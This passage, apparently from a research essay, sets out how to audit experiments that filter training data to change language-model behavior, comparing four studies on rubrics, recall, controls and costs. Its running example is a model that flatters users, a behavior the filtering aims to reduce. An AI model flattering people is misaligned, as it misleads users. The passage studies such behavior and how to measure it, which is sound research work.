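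2. *Removing a stated share of the examples that meet this rubric changed the behavior.* This also requires a recall estimate based on the training data, including examples that the filter left in, and labelers who mostly agree about the rubric. The researcher must then separate the effect of the wrong removals, for example by putting them back.
3. *Examples with the trait cause the behavior.* Here the researcher must also show that the trait itself is responsible, and not something that tends to accompany it. Flattering replies might be unusually long, for example, or come mostly from one source. One test is to replace each flattering reply with a version that differs only in lacking the flattery. Another is to add flattering replies to data known to contain none and see whether the model starts to flatter.

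The mock audit supports the claim that removing about 91% of the replies that meet the rubric lowered flattery by about 14 points. It doesn't yet show that the flattery in those replies, rather than something else about them, was responsible for the drop. It also doesn't explain why the model still flatters in 26% of conversations when only the flattery is removed. The remaining flattery could come from the roughly 900 missed replies, from other training data or from an earlier stage of training.

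The causal claim doesn't always require a recall estimate, since a program can sometimes identify every example with the trait, as in *Countdown-Code*.

### What four studies reported

The table compares four filtering experiments with the checklist. None was designed as an audit, and most tested whether an approach worked at all.

| | Chen and colleagues (Anthropic) | O'Brien and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*) | Tice and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*) | Rosser and Lee (OLMo) |
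| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric | General description; link to an example | Prompts, sample terms and code | Term categories with examples; full lists promised | Full prompt for one of seven behaviors |
| Grader and threshold | Threshold of 0.939; small model not named | Both | Matching rules | Both |
| Amount removed | Not stated | 8.42% and 9.36% of documents (strong filter) | 9.30% and 7.88% of data | 10% and 25% of documents |
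| Precision on training data | Hand check, no figure | No figure; "likely" many false positives | No figure | No figure |
| Recall on training data | No; F1 on synthetic documents | No; 98% on a separate test set | No; 100% on documents used to build the list | No; 97.3% in the financial advice test |
| Trait remaining | No | No | No | Only in the financial advice test |
| Agreement between labelers | No | No | No | No figure |
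| Errors by subtype | No | Examples by source, no rates | Reasons for removal, not errors | No |
| Controls | Equal dataset size | Equal training length; extra practice on multiple choice | Equal training length; added documents | Random removal; test with a known cause |
| Runs per dataset | Not stated | One | One | Not stated |
| Outcome measure | Answer key; same question set used to test the classifiers | Answer key; filter built from papers behind the questions | Fixed answers; questions and filter both drew on AI safety writing | Different model from the filter, same rubric |

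The biggest gap is recall, which none of the four studies estimated from a random sample of its own training data. Their results therefore don't show how much of the trait the filters left in the data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this gap but don't fill it, much as the diet researchers mentioned measurement error but didn't correct for it.

The outcome measures are also not fully independent of the filter. A multiple-choice test with an answer key avoids a judge's biases, but O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from a collection that includes the papers behind some of the test questions. Their filter was therefore especially well suited to removing what the test covers, and the score may be a weaker measure of related knowledge from other sources. This is a bigger problem for the claim that the model lacks the knowledge than for the claim that the filter lowered test scores.

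A filtered model might score badly because the filter removed practice with multiple-choice questions. In one study, a control worth copying was to train both the unfiltered model and a filtered one on more of these questions. Both scores rose by about 2 points and the gap of roughly 10 points remained, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain it.

Anthropic's experiment and *Deep Ignorance* support the claim that a particular filter changed the behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* supports it more tentatively because it had one model per dataset. In that paper, Tice and colleagues scored several checkpoints from late in training, but checkpoints from one run can't show how much separate runs would differ. Their experiments with added documents are separate evidence for the causal claim. Rosser and Lee's main results show that particular filters did little more than random removal. Their financial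 advice test comes closest to establishing a cause because they knew which examples were risky.

Some of these gaps can still be filled. O'Brien and colleagues have released their data and filtering code, so anyone could estimate the filter's recall by labeling a random sample of the documents it left in, without training another model.

### The cost of an audit

In a full audit of a pretraining experiment, the labels are affordable but the training runs cost too much. The mock audit has four datasets with five runs each. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. At an assumed price of $1.75 an hour, 20 such runs would cost $700,000, compared with $70,000 for a single pair of models. The compute contract for all of the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining runs was $476,000.

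Labeling is much cheaper. If two people each label 3,600 chat replies at one minute per reply and earn $50 an hour, the labels cost $6,000. Biology documents need experts, but at five minutes each and $100 an hour, 3,000 labels would cost $25,000, less than one training run.

Labels from a language model cost even less. *Deep Ignorance* appears to have used 0.14% of the compute for one training run to label about 75,000 documents with Llama 3.3 70B. Labeling 3,000 unflagged documents as well would have taken about 0.006%. People would still need to check some of these labels, but the compute required is no reason to leave recall unmeasured.

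A short fine-tuning run takes hours, not days, so repeating it a few times may well cost less than paying people to label thousands of examples. Rosser and Lee report that retraining took up most of their time and money, but they compare it with automated scoring, not human labels. Researchers who fine-tune can usually afford controls and repeated runs, while those who pretrain should spend first on labels and run their controls on smaller models or in a short final stage of training. Results from smaller models are weaker evidence, since a filter's effect can change with model size.

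A minimum audit could consist of:

- the rubric, grader, threshold and amount removed, which cost almost nothing to publish;
- human labels for 200 removed examples and 1,000 random retained ones;
- one random-removal control, on a smaller model if necessary;
- at least two training runs per dataset, or a plain statement that there was only one;
- a human check of 100 answers that the outcome judge passed.

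At a minute each, the 1,200 labels take one person about 20 hours and give only a rough estimate of recall. In the running example, if one of the 1,000 labeled replies that the filter retained were flattering, recall could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. That range is too wide for a precise correction, but it would rule out a filter that had missed most of the flattery.
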